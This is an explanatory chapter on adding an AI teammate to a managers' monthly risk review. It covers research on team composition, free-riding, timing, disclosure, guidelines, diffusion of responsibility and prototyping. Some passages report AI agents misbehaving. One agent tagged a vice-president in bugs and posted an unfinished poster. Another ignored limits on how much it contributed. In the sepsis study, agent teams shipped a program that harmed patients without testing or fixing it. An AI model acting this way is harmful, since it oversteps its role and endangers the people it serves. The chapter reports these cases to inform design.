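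In the risk review, a machine that overshot as much as the students' agent did would add about twenty risks to the managers' sixty, bringing the page to eighty. It is therefore better to set the machine's contribution as a fixed number of risks than as a share. The software that posts the risks should do the counting, so that the designer can be sure of the number even if the model ignores its instructions.

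### More machines than people

In a ScholarSpace paper by Yuan, Specker and Schwabe, AI teammates outnumbered people four to three. The AI teammates supplied half of the top ideas and contributed to process gains for the people in the team.

But the people also lost some confidence and experienced attention blocking, in which following other members' ideas uses up the attention they need for their own. The study was exploratory and tested only one ratio of people to machines, so it doesn't show at what ratio these losses begin. A team of three people and one machine might have had most of the gains and few of the losses.

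Extra agents may also make the ideas less useful. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of six GPT-4.1 agents had more novel but less useful ideas than teams of three, and overall creativity was about the same. In human teams, usefulness rose with size. A company looking for a new product might accept less useful ideas in exchange for novelty, but the managers can shortlist only about ten risks and would spend much of FastFocus weeding out far-fetched ones.

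One machine is enough for five managers. If they later want more variety, the designer can give the same machine a different role each month, such as an insurer or a large customer, without adding anything to the page.

### Whether people write less

People may free-ride on a machine, as they do in human groups. Memmert and Tavanapour (2023), in *Towards Human-AI-Collaboration in Brainstorming*, found signs of this among 24 people who brainstormed with GPT-3, and also signs that the model's ideas stimulated their thinking.

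*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (Memmert and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which seventy-five people, nearly all informatics students, spent ten minutes thinking of ways to reduce food waste. About half worked alone, and the others could press a button for three ideas from GPT-3.5 and copy any they liked. The median person working alone wrote five ideas, while the median person with the button wrote four but ended up with seven including the copied ones. The drop from five to four was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the result is tentative.

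Some participants admitted to slacking ("I became lazy", one wrote). Others spent their time reading and judging the model's ideas instead of writing their own, and the two groups reported about the same mental load. Memmert and colleagues suggest this may be "smart loafing", in which people save effort on the part the machine does well. They conclude that the effort had mostly moved from writing to choosing. That shift would be good if people wanted only a list of ideas.

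The managers also need to feel responsible for the risk review. None of the participants with the button felt fully responsible for their list, and only six of 37 felt fully responsible for the four ideas they picked as their best. Participants felt more responsible when more of the ideas were their own. If the managers mostly approve risks the machine suggested, they may feel that the resulting plans belong to somebody else, which would be a much greater loss than one risk per manager.

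Not everyone reacts the same way. Memmert, Mies and Bittner (2024), in an earlier paper with the same main title, split 58 people by a creativity test and found that the less creative ones produced more ideas with support from GPT-4. And people may not slack off at all when the machine writes next to them in a group, as in the student trial. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, had groups of four or five baseball fans predict the results of 34 games in an online chat. In half of the trials, an agent looked up facts the group was missing and posted them unasked. It wrote 18 percent of the messages, and the people each wrote 0.66 messages a minute with or without it.

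The agent also reduced the groups' error in predicting the winner by 25 percent, but it didn't help them predict the total number of runs. Three of the four researchers work for the company that makes the chat platform, and looking things up helps more in a chat about baseball than in a risk review. Still, these groups were the same size as the managers' groups, and the machine had much the same role.

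A plausible interpretation is that people write less when they can request ideas from the machine, but write as much as usual when it is one contributor among several. Nobody has compared the two arrangements directly. The managers can guard against free riding with little effort by listing their own risks before they see any of the machine's.

### When the machine should write

Current models are bad at deciding when to contribute, which matters if a designer leaves the timing to them. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people chat in small groups, write messages that an AI could usefully have added, and mark when they would have welcomed each one. The researchers then had 15 models go through the chats turn by turn and decide when to post the messages.

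The models posted 46.4 percent of their messages before any participant would have wanted them, and only 1 percent too late. They posted at a moment some participant considered ideal 19 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent when they could see the whole conversation first. Their reasoning almost always included a case for the message's relevance and almost never mentioned waiting. The task is hard for people too. Outsiders who tried it were right 23.7 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent for the best model.

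A risk the machine raises at a bad time does less damage on a shared page than in a chat, because there is no conversation to interrupt, but it can still distract people. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an earlier study of Koala, a brainstorming agent for the messaging program Slack. Participants preferred working with Koala but felt overwhelmed by its unprompted contributions.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the risk review. Teams in the study listed the risks and benefits of an AI product. The first tool posted ideas every five to seven minutes. Participants found it intrusive, one called it patronising, and its long texts stopped the discussion while everyone read. The researchers replaced it with a tool that gives hints when the team asks and keeps its suggestions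 to 10–15 words.

They then compared teams with and without the new tool in ten workshops with 54 people. Teams with the tool listed 48 percent more risks, benefits and remedies for a chatbot companion, and their ideas were better by most measures. For a system that allocates kidneys to patients, they listed 22 percent more, but the quality hardly improved. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or running out of time, and one participant noticed that people became less critical of it under time pressure.

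Govers and colleagues conclude that AI should organise ideas and supply expertise instead of adding ideas as another team member, which counts against the role chosen for the risk review. But their participants were strangers assessing an imaginary product, so they had no real problem, like the boiler, to keep quiet about. A hint such as "think about old equipment" still relies on the operations manager to mention the boiler, whereas a complete risk written by the machine names it directly. The kidney result suggests that general knowledge is not much use for specialised risks, which is a reason to give the machine the company's own documents.

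The designer can still follow most of their advice. The managers should have time to list their own risks first. The machine's risks should be short and arrive well before the end, while there is still time to question them. A timer can control when they appear, without relying on the model to time them.

### Whether the managers should know

The one real advantage of hiding the machine is that people judge its ideas as they would anyone's. Hiding it is also easy. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 905 people chatted in groups of three, some of which included one or two AI agents under ordinary first names. Participants recognised only 30.8 percent of the AI teammates and mistook 27.6 percent of their human teammates for machines.

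The agents influenced the groups anyway. Some had instructions to be supportive and others to be contrarian. In groups of two people and one contrarian agent, psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished for it, was about two thirds of a standard deviation lower than in all-human groups, and the discussion was worse too. One supportive agent improved the discussion. These effects held up when Yan and colleagues took into account how well people had spotted the agents. (The contrarian agent did have one benefit: people in its groups improved more on a survival puzzle with a known answer.)

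So a line or two in the instructions about the machine's manner can change how freely people talk, even if they don't know the machine is there. Telling the risk-review machine to play devil's advocate would be a mistake, because the review depends on people admitting problems in their own departments. The machine should suggest additional risks without challenging the ones managers raise.

The managers should also know which risks are the machine's. If "the boiler is overdue for replacement" appears on an anonymous page, the operations manager will wonder which of four colleagues wrote it. Labeling the machine's risks prevents that suspicion. Managers also need the label to know how to check a risk, since they can ask a colleague what a vague sentence means but have to look up the machine's source. And because the review is monthly, the managers would eventually find out if a machine had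 been contributing without their knowledge, and would then have reason to doubt the earlier lists.

A label may lead some managers to dismiss good risks. None of these experiments compared the same agent with and without a label, so how much this matters is unknown. But the labeled agent in the baseball chats still improved the groups' predictions.

### A setup and script for the risk review

This is how the designer might set up the machine:

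| Part | Instruction or setting |
|---|---|
| Role | "You suggest risks to the managers of finance, operations, sales, IT and personnel. You represent no department. Look for risks that appear in the documents but not on the page." |
| Question | "What could cost us money or customers in the next three months?" |
| Sources | Incident reports, insurance claims and supplier contracts that all five managers may read |
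| Form | "Write one plain sentence of at most 20 words, with no headline. Add the name and date of the document." |
| Limits | "Do not comment on, rate or reword a manager's risk. Do not name employees." |
| Amount | The software posts up to four risks at minute 10 and up to four more at minute 13, marked as the machine's |
| Technology | Model, version and settings, with the date |

The software runs the script shortly before each of the two posting times:

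1. "Here is everything on the page. List the risks it covers. Count different wordings of the same risk once."
2. "Write ten risks that answer the question and are not on your list. For each, quote the passage in the documents that supports it."
3. "Choose up to four that would cost the most if nobody planned for them. Leave out any that a later document shows to be settled. If fewer than four are left, return fewer."

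The managers need a script too. At minute 5 the finance manager says, "Write your own risks first, one sentence each, and aim for five. At minute 10 the program will add a few, marked as its own. Build on the useful ones. If one is wrong, cross it out and write a few words about why."

This differs from the sample prompts of Schwabe and colleagues in several places. The form of a risk is fixed, so the machine doesn't need to study the group's tone, and the first step checks for duplicates instead. It leaves out Osborn's rules about quantity and wild ideas because the managers have to be able to check what the machine writes. The drawback is that the machine can't raise a risk that no document mentions, such as a competitor cutting its prices. The sales manager is more likely to hear about that anyway. The designer can relax the rule if the machine proves reliable.

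The date next to each document helps people spot outdated warnings, such as those about a supplier the company dropped two years ago. A struck-out risk should stay readable so that the operations manager can't hide the boiler risk with one click. The software should also save the risks that the third step rejects. If one of them later costs the company money, the designer will know that the machine found it and the third step wrongly rejected it.

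Setting the machine's contribution at eight risks is a judgement. Eight is fewer than the average manager writes, which seems right for a new teammate when earlier machines produced weaker ideas than people did. It also leaves the managers room for 72 risks before the page reaches eighty. If they write the usual sixty, the page has 68, so each of the five pages in FastFocus has 13 or 14 risks instead of 12. If twenty minutes is too short for shortening the list, the designer should cut the machine's eight before asking the managers to write less.

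## Guidelines for the people, the machine and the organisation

The managers and the machine now each have a script for the meeting, but neither script covers what happens outside it. For example, two days before the review, the sales manager might privately ask the machine to find whatever it can about the boiler. Or somebody might save a half-negotiated supplier contract in the shared folder, and the machine might post a risk based on a clause that nobody has agreed to. A guideline, by contrast, is a general rule for a kind of situation, and whoever it addresses has to work out what it requires in each case.

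*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens without such rules. A large technology company gave more than 20 of its teams an AI agent that could read their documents, file bug reports and message people without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. In one team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. In another, somebody mentioned in the chat that a poster was coming along well, and the agent posted a link to the unfinished poster. A human colleague would not have needed a rule to avoid doing either of these things. The designer can add a line to the prompt after each incident, but the next incident will probably be different.

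Guidelines can also set rules for people. A prompt can limit the machine to eight risks, but it can't make the company train the managers or decide who is responsible for a mistake. One of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees wanted a code of conduct for agents, like the one for employees, with company-wide rules and additions for each team.

The difference between a guideline and a script is smaller for the machine, because a guideline in its system prompt becomes part of the script. Yurrita and colleagues, who wrote the most thorough guidelines so far for teams of people and language-model agents, expect guidelines to reach the agent through its training or its system prompt.

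### The 24 guidelines

Yurrita and colleagues address each guideline to one or more of four parties: the agent, the people who work with it, the team designer and the organisation, which mainly means higher management. The team designer is roughly equivalent to a team's manager, though several people may share the job.

The guidelines follow the stages of a team's work, starting with those that come before the work begins. During active collaboration, the team alternates between planning and doing. Completion ends one round of work and prepares the next. Continuous learning and affect management (dealing with feelings and relationships) go on throughout. The table paraphrases the guidelines and names who would act on each in the risk review.

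| Stage | Guideline | Who acts in the risk review |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Plan the team around what the organisation needs | Company |
| Early | Choose the medium of interaction to suit the team | Designer |
| Early | Make agents modular, so that the team's structure can change | Designer |
| Early | Fit agents into the existing infrastructure | Designer |
| Early | Tell teammates what you can and can't do | Machine |
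| Early | Adapt to the person's characteristics | Machine |
| Early | Provide training in AI | Company |
| Early | Customise the agent's behaviour for the task | Designer |
| Active | Break the task down together | Designer and managers |
| Active | Provide sources, signs of uncertainty and ways to give feedback | Machine |
| Active | Use prompts to check the output | Managers |
| Active | Communicate plainly, with a view to action | Machine |
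| Active | Match unprompted behaviour to the team's way of working | Designer and machine |
| Active | Share the initiative on tasks that depend on each other | Managers and machine |
| Active | Let the team see what the agent is doing | Machine |
| Active | Correct agents that stray from the team's goals | Managers |
| Completion | Write down what the team learned | Managers |
| Completion | Be open about what the language model contributed | Managers |
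| Learning | Allow for changes in people's knowledge and in the system | Designer |
| Learning | Learn from past interactions and feedback | Managers and machine |
| Learning | Audit the team periodically | Company |
| Affect | Evaluate the effects of the agent's personality and embodiment | Designer |
| Affect | Adapt to people's emotional needs, when appropriate | Machine |
| Affect | Support the team in managing its relationships | Company |

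A third of the guidelines apply before work starts, and the designer of the risk review has already followed several of these by choosing the shared page, the role and the documents. The last three hardly matter for a program that has no name and posts eight sentences a month, but they would matter a great deal for an agent that chats with the managers all day.

### How Yurrita and colleagues developed them

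The work began with a workshop for 15 experts on human-AI teams. They watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, and imagined building a version that was better at teamwork. The organisers gave them two older sets of guidelines to turn into requirements. The experts objected that the guidelines were mostly about what the AI should do and gave people little advice on how to adapt to it. They wanted separate advice for people and machines because the relationship is unequal. They also wanted the advice to change as the team gained experience.

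The researchers then searched a database of computing research, found 241 papers on people working with language models, and kept the 93 that met their criteria. These papers gave them 481 recommendations, many of them overlapping. Where a paper made no recommendation, they derived one from its results. For example, they turned a finding that AI characters should have emotional intelligence into advice to build it in. They sorted the recommendations and the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines.

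Ten more experts reviewed these guidelines, five in a survey and five by thinking aloud. Each read about something going wrong between a person and an AI assistant for health, coding, legal work or travel, and used the guidelines to think of ways to prevent it. The researchers discarded one survey because the answers got noticeably worse partway through. They then merged three pairs of overlapping guidelines, which left 24.

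There is evidence that experts mostly understand the guidelines and can derive sensible actions from them, but nobody has yet compared teams that follow them with teams that don't. The guidelines also draw on research beyond agents in teams, because there were few studies of that subject by mid-2025. All 25 experts worked at universities, and one of them doubted whether the advice on documentation would work in real organisations, where people write "really bad documentation".

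The reviewers judged all the guidelines relevant to the legal and coding assistants, but several irrelevant to the travel assistant, which they saw as something a customer uses once. One of them asked, "Who is the team here?" The guidelines do apply to the risk review, because the same people meet every month at work.

### Showing sources without inviting blind trust

The guideline on sources is sensible but hard to get right. The managers can't judge a risk if they don't know where it came from. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* describes teams that couldn't fully verify what an AI member told them. They discussed its contributions but often rejected them and fell back on what the majority preferred, even when the majority was wrong. The managers could likewise reject a true warning about the boiler if only the operations manager could confirm it. The designer limited the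 machine to documents open to all five managers to protect privacy, but this rule also makes the machine easier to believe.

But the experts who reviewed the guidelines worried that step-by-step explanations and lists of sources, though appropriate, might lead people to rely on the agent too much. Yurrita and colleagues responded by changing "explanations" to "information" in the guideline on checking output. That is a small change for the size of the problem. A document's name beside a risk may reassure the managers because it looks as if somebody could check it, and then nobody does.

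The guideline also recommends showing signs of uncertainty. A percentage beside each risk would be easy to add but probably harmful, since a language model can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty in its output. The document's date is a cruder sign, but the managers know what it means. The feedback method may be the most useful part. Managers write a reason when they cross out a risk, and the designer can read those reasons after each meeting to find out what the machine keeps getting wrong.

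### Matching the team's way of working

The guideline on unprompted behaviour leaves the most to judgement, because the same behaviour can please one team and annoy another. In the study by Qadri and colleagues, one person was impressed when the agent asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. Another described it interrupting a lively debate to suggest a meeting, when the people debating were perfectly happy. A third participant pointed out that such a suggestion is worse than noise, because somebody then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague when neither of them wanted one.

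The agent also affected people's behaviour even when it was silent. Several felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places it couldn't see. The managers could easily do the same if they think the machine reads everything they write. They may settle the awkward risks over lunch, and the review would then miss the risks it is meant to cover.

Participants wanted an agent to earn its freedom as a new employee does, by doing easy tasks well before it gets harder ones. Anthropic's *What a strong team looks like*, a lesson for people who work in teams with AI agents, also recommends giving agents responsibility gradually, along with clear roles, a written "north star" and access to the right information. This advice is notable because Anthropic sells such agents.

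When a person is good at one task, that is usually some evidence that they will be good at a similar one. This may not hold for a machine. One participant noticed that the agent could be excellent at debugging and still get every social norm wrong, which is rare in people. The managers should therefore extend the machine's freedom one task at a time. For example, if it identified risks well for a year, that would not show that it can rate them.

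### What earlier guidelines assumed about the machine

People have written guidelines for machine team members for more than twenty years, and each set fits the machines its authors knew. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from what people expect of each other. Anyone who works with others enters into a "Basic Compact", an agreement, usually unspoken, to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and signal before dropping out. The ten challenges are what a machine would need for this. It must:

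- enter into the compact;
- model what the others intend;
- be predictable;
- accept direction;
- reveal its own status and intentions;
- interpret other people's signals;
- negotiate goals;
- plan collaboratively;
- help to manage attention;
- keep down the costs of coordination.

Klein and colleagues had in mind a machine something like an autopilot. When ice builds up on a wing, the automation may compensate without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can do, and then hand over a plane that is already in trouble. Klein and colleagues thought no machine foreseeable at the time could fully join the compact. Future ones might join as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance.

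Current models understand language far better than that, although the agent in the study by Qadri and colleagues privately rebuked someone for a sarcastic joke. Klein and colleagues gave a different warning that still applies. Making agents more adaptable can make them less predictable, and people may be reluctant to adjust to a system that keeps adjusting to them. This counts against the recent guideline that an agent should adapt to the person's characteristics. If five managers read the same page, the machine should write it in the same form for all of them every month.

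MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, turned similar ideas into requirements. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) organises research from a 2016–17 literature search under ten themes. Several are familiar from interdependence analysis, such as observability, predictability and directability. Others include directing attention, common ground and calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves. The guide also contains interview methods and adaptable requirements. Walker, Dominguez and colleagues explain in *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance* that the guide uses requirements because buyers of military systems were not systematically applying the research, and requirements are easier to put into practice.

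Using these themes as requirements works if a developer can specify the machine before building it. The managers' company buys an existing general model. It can instruct the model, restrict what it reads and test what it does, but it can't demand a different one, and the supplier may replace the model next month. The themes still make a good checklist, but the company has to turn the requirements into tests and repeat them after each update.

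Amershi and colleagues' 18 guidelines (2019) are for designers of AI systems that interact with users. They assume one person using one system, so they don't cover what happens when several people want different things from the system. The workshop experts criticised this set and one other for concentrating on the AI.

Yurrita and colleagues assume that the agent talks in ordinary language, uses other software and is technically able to follow the guidelines it receives. The last assumption is weakest for guidelines that depend on counting or timing, which agents have handled badly in trials, so ordinary software should enforce those.

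Good advice may go unused. Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) concede in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* that forty years of extensive design guidance for people and machines has lacked large-scale impact. A designer who gives the five managers all 24 guidelines can expect them to remember very few.

### Preparing people for the machine

Several guidelines concern what people know about the machine and expect from it. In a survey by Graupner and colleagues, in the ScholarSpace collection, ratings of AI's usefulness fell, most of all for handling relationships. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign of unmet expectations, but people may also have learned which jobs AI was good for.

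The team members had found AI most useful for planning, but the nine AI experts whom Graupner and colleagues interviewed valued it for carrying out the work and worried about losing control if it did the planning. Both groups could be right, since an agent can help greatly with a plan and still leave people feeling that it isn't theirs. For the risk review, this supports keeping the machine away from decisions about what to do.

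The researchers recommend attention to six things: introducing the AI, managing expectations, telling positive stories about it, managing change, working out shifts in people's roles, and keeping up social contact. The second and third conflict, because if disappointment is the problem, success stories before the first meeting may well make it worse. In another paper in the collection, Meyers and colleagues found that people's beliefs about automation, including high expectations and all-or-nothing thinking, affected how they behaved towards a machine, beyond the effect of the machine's own features. A manager who thinks in all-or-nothing terms might dismiss the machine after one bad risk, so it would be better to show all five managers a few bad risks in advance.

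How the machine is introduced to a team matters too. One of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" and disliked nearly everything it did. Another couldn't remember anybody agreeing to receive private messages from it, although each team could limit such messages to a list of people who had agreed. People may not feel they have consented just because an administrator recorded their consent on a settings page.

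### Naming one person to check

Any manager may cross out one of the machine's risks. It sounds like a safeguard, but each manager may assume that another has checked.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this problem in teams made up only of AI agents. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

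The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, but 5 points or less with two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to fix it once they had discovered the harm. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap across the models.

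The researchers tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Every programmer is personally responsible for safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Programmers must report concerns to the project manager | Didn't close the gap |
| The project manager first writes a safety document for everyone | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
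| One programmer is the safety lead and may change any file | Helped with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Closed the gap reliably |

The second row is the most instructive for the risk review, because most groups would make everyone responsible. The lead had a defined duty and the power to act on it outside its own part of the program.

The results were less clear when the agents built a program to recommend news articles. The lead and the document together again worked best, but they only partly closed the gap for one model, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of that gap. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, and no team included a person.

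The claim that naming a checker would help five managers and a machine is therefore an inference. One reason to think it would help is that the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on people, who are slower to help in an emergency when others are present. Another is that a participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues described a "bystander effect" in a mixed team. The agent reacted to a request for help in the chat, and colleagues wrongly assumed somebody was dealing with it. But the managers know each other and have reputations to protect, so they may need a formal role less than the agents did. Naming one checker may even encourage the other four to stop checking.

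The role is easy to try. The finance manager is busy leading the meeting, and the operations manager has the boiler to worry about, so the IT manager could do it. The finance manager can take over for risks that concern IT.

### Five guidelines for the risk review

The designer can turn five of the guidelines into rules short enough to fit on one sheet of paper:

| Guideline | Who acts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
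| Provide sources and ways to give feedback | Machine and designer | Every risk names its document. The designer reads the reasons for crossed-out risks after each meeting. |
| Match the team's way of working | Designer | The machine writes only on the shared page, during the brainstorm. It sends no messages and takes no private requests. |
| Correct agents that stray | IT manager | The IT manager checks the machine's risks, can remove any of them from the list and can stop the machine. |
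| Provide training | Company | Before the first meeting, the managers see good and bad risks from the trial runs. Each then agrees or objects to the machine joining. |
| Audit the team | Company | Twice a year, someone from outside the group checks what is in the folder, who can read it and which model is running. |

The second rule settles the sales manager's private request. The fifth rule would eventually catch the half-negotiated contract, but twice a year is not often enough, so the managers should also agree to put only final documents in the folder.

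The third rule needs care because there isn't time to read eight documents during a brainstorm. The machine's script already makes it quote the passage behind each risk, and the software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the document. The IT manager then only has to act when somebody picks one of the machine's risks for the short list in FastFocus. Before the finance manager adds the risk, the IT manager reads the passage aloud, and the others can say whether it supports the risk. This takes perhaps half a minute each time and keeps the other four listening.

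## Building and trying out prototypes

The risk review now has an agenda, two scripts and a sheet of rules, but nobody has tried any of them. The designer can act out the managers' part at a desk but has to run the machine's part. One run is not enough, because the same prompt produces different risks each time and a new model may behave differently.

If the machine posts an outdated warning in one meeting out of ten, a designer who tries it once has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tries it three times still has a 73 percent chance. Even after twenty clean runs, the true failure rate could be almost 14 percent, because at that rate twenty clean runs in a row would still happen one time in twenty. So the designer needs many quick runs to learn what the machine does, and a few slower ones with the managers to learn how they respond.

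| Prototype | What it can show | What it can't show | Cost for the risk review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Gaps in the plan | What the machine would really write | An hour |
| Person playing the machine | How people react to a given behaviour | Whether a machine can behave that way | The managers' time, and someone to play the part |
| Model run from prompts | What the machine writes and how much it varies | How people react to it | An afternoon or two |
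| Configurable system in live use | What people do with it over months | Which of many changes caused an effect | Months, with real mistakes |

The table follows the traditional order of cost, which dates from when conversational machines were expensive to build. If the machine only produces text, running a model is now cheaper than finding a person to imitate the machine.

### Written scenarios

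Wang and Lu (2025), in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, illustrate a proposed software architecture with a story about Mei, a product strategist whose roadmaps, hiring forecasts and customer feedback are scattered across many files. The story makes the architecture easier to understand, but it isn't evidence that the architecture works, because Wang and Lu also decided what the machine does. The 2018 boardroom story has the same weakness, since its machine asks exactly the right question.

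A scenario is more useful if the writer tries to make the plan fail. For example, a designer who writes out the risk review minute by minute, with the IT manager on holiday, will find that nobody reads aloud the passages on which the machine based its list of risks, because the finance manager steps in only for risks that concern IT. The designer can easily name a deputy at this stage.

### A person secretly playing the machine

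In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person controls some or all of what the participants take to be a machine. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study a machine teammate with a vote. Two English teachers and a program named AESER ranked three school essays together. They first assessed the essays separately, then presented their rankings in turn, discussed them for up to fifteen minutes and decided by majority vote.

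AESER's scores came from a model that the researchers had trained on essays by American schoolchildren. But no program at the time could follow a live discussion well enough, so a researcher listened in, muted and off camera, and chose what AESER did next. The choices were limited, which kept the researcher from making AESER cleverer than a real program could be. To answer a question, for example, the researcher picked its type, and the software filled in a template with the model's scores and sentences from the essays.

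Zheng and colleagues first tried AESER on four pairs of students, in two rounds, and made three changes:

- The students wanted to know what AESER could do and how it worked, so the researchers prepared answers.
- AESER stated its conclusions so firmly that they sounded like a "reference answer", so the researchers had it admit doubt when the model couldn't clearly separate two essays.
- The hidden researcher had been making up AESER's questions on the spot, which was hard work and made it inconsistent. In the final version the software wrote the questions, and the researcher only decided when to ask one, usually after about five seconds of silence.

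Then twenty teachers used AESER in ten pairs. Nine of the ten groups finished with the ranking AESER had proposed at the start. In the tenth, AESER changed its ranking at the teachers' suggestion. Eleven teachers had begun with a different ranking from AESER's, and seven of them switched to AESER's. Yet AESER said little in most of the discussions, and one teacher felt it had "no presence". Teachers who switched often credited their colleague's arguments, but one admitted to doubting her own ranking when she saw that the AI and the other teacher agreed.

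No teachers did the task without AESER, so we can't tell how many would have switched anyway. But the result should worry the designer of the risk review, because the machine there can post a risk that supports one manager against another, even though it has no vote.

The teachers also found AESER rigid, because it couldn't take in their arguments or say why a sentence was bad. That result is now outdated, since the rigidity came largely from the templates and a current language model could answer most of the questions that AESER couldn't. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers hired five customer-support professionals to play a travel-booking chatbot, so that the results would still apply when real chatbots improved. The drawback is that a person may be better than any machine in ways that affect the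 result.

For the risk review, a person is most useful for making mistakes on purpose. A good model may go months without posting an outdated warning, and the designer can't wait that long to find out whether the managers would notice one.

### A model run from prompts

Klieger, Charitsis and colleagues (2024) built ChatCollab, a system in which people and AI agents work together in a Slack channel. An administrator gives each agent a name and a job description, and writes a paragraph of rules for all of them. Whenever something happens in the channel, each agent decides whether to write a message, produce a file or do nothing. The agents aren't told which of their colleagues are human, so a person can take over any agent's role by joining the channel under its name.

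In the main test, three AI agents running on GPT-4 acted as chief executive, product manager and developer, and built a tic-tac-toe game for a human client. The rules required the developer to wait until the chief executive had approved the product manager's requirements. The developer did wait, and it logged the missing requirements as the reason.

Klieger and colleagues ran the project three times under each of eight conditions, adding a different line to the house rules for each experimental one. They then had a model sort all 237 messages by type, and it agreed with human coders on 78 percent of the messages they checked. The job descriptions made a difference. Suggestions made up 19 percent of the chief executive's messages, compared with 11 percent of the product manager's. The added lines also had an effect. Telling the agents to ask for opinions increased the number of messages asking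 for or giving opinions by 600 percent, but the absolute increase was small because a run had only about ten messages.

The designers made each agent pause for a random 3 to 15 seconds between decisions, because an agent that reacts to every event is expensive to run and leaves people little room to speak. They acknowledge that a fixed rule might make results easier to compare.

ChatCollab shows how easily a designer can experiment with prompts, but we learn very little about people from its experiments. The same person played the client every time and followed a playbook: greet the agents, state the requirements, answer questions and ask about progress if work stalled. The client never changed the requirements halfway through or lost patience. Building the game was also too easy a task to separate good systems from very good ones, as ChatCollab and a rival system, ChatDev, both met all twenty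 criteria for the finished program. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet done a user study.

The designer of the risk review could go further and have a model play all five managers. That would be a decent test of the software, but it wouldn't show how a real operations manager's embarrassment about the boiler might affect the review.

### Real words, staged timing

Some prototypes combine a real model with a hidden person. In *Exploring Collaborative GenAI Agents in Synchronous Group Settings*, Johnson, Peralta and colleagues (2025) tried this with 25 professionals from six existing teams, including a non-profit board and a group of university staff. (This is a different Johnson from the one who developed interdependence analysis.) Participants wore mixed-reality headsets, which show virtual objects in the real room, and saw human-like agents sitting at their table. Each agent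 played an expert in technology, sustainability or ethics.

The group discussed whether their city should install street lights with cameras and sensors. A GPT model wrote what the agents said, while a hidden facilitator decided when they spoke or raised a hand. After five minutes, each participant talked privately with one agent for another five, and then the group came back together. The participants also built their ideal agent out of Lego, and 19 of them gave interviews some days later.

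The researchers call this a "provotype", a prototype meant to provoke discussion. They didn't evaluate its features, so the study produced no improved second version, only design recommendations, some of which conflict with choices made in the prototype. Participants tended to prefer agents that didn't look human, because this reminded them that the agents weren't. Some wanted private conversations with an agent so that it wouldn't sway the whole group. Others preferred a shared conversation, as in the risk review, because the group could question the agent's claims together.

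These were real teams, which is rare in this research. But they had spent only a few minutes with the agents, most had little experience of AI or mixed reality, and people who dislike new technology were less likely to volunteer. Their answers can reasonably serve as a list of things to watch for, but not as a forecast of what they would do after a year with the agents.

Rayan and Dow (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of AI to Augment Thinking Within and In-between Meetings*, prototyped first with a person playing the AI and then with a model. Rayan, Kanetkar and colleagues (2024) describe the first prototype in detail in *Exploring the Potential for Generative AI-based Conversational Cues for Real-Time Collaborative Ideation*. People brainstormed aloud online while a human facilitator sent them written cues. Some cues asked for more depth on a topic, and others introduced a new angle or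 kept the group on time. Afterwards the participants judged whether each cue had been helpful and timely. The participants had missed nearly half of the cues.

The second prototype, CueTip, transcribed the conversation and had a model write the cues. The designers added a notification and a chime because people had missed cues before. They then tested CueTip on pairs of people, in the same room or separate rooms, with or without cues. The pairs with cues didn't have significantly more ideas, but their ideas covered a wider range of topics, which matters when listing risks. Some participants found the cues distracting, and the cues tended to be repetitive. Rayan and Dow have tried adding some controlled randomness but have not yet evaluated it.

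CueTip sent a cue every minute, which made the experiment fair but ignored the first study's finding that timing was crucial. The experiment is therefore a better test of the cues' content than of whether a machine can facilitate. Participants also missed cues, and the same could happen in the risk review because the managers will be busy typing at minute 10. The finance manager should therefore announce the machine's list of risks when it appears.

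### Live use

The best documented workplace trial of 2026 is by Qadri and colleagues, whose agent sent more than 11,000 responses over five months. The trial exposed problems that would be hard to foresee in a rehearsal. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it mistook differences between old and new versions for errors. One morning a group of developers arrived to find many comments about these supposed errors and lost working time dealing with them.

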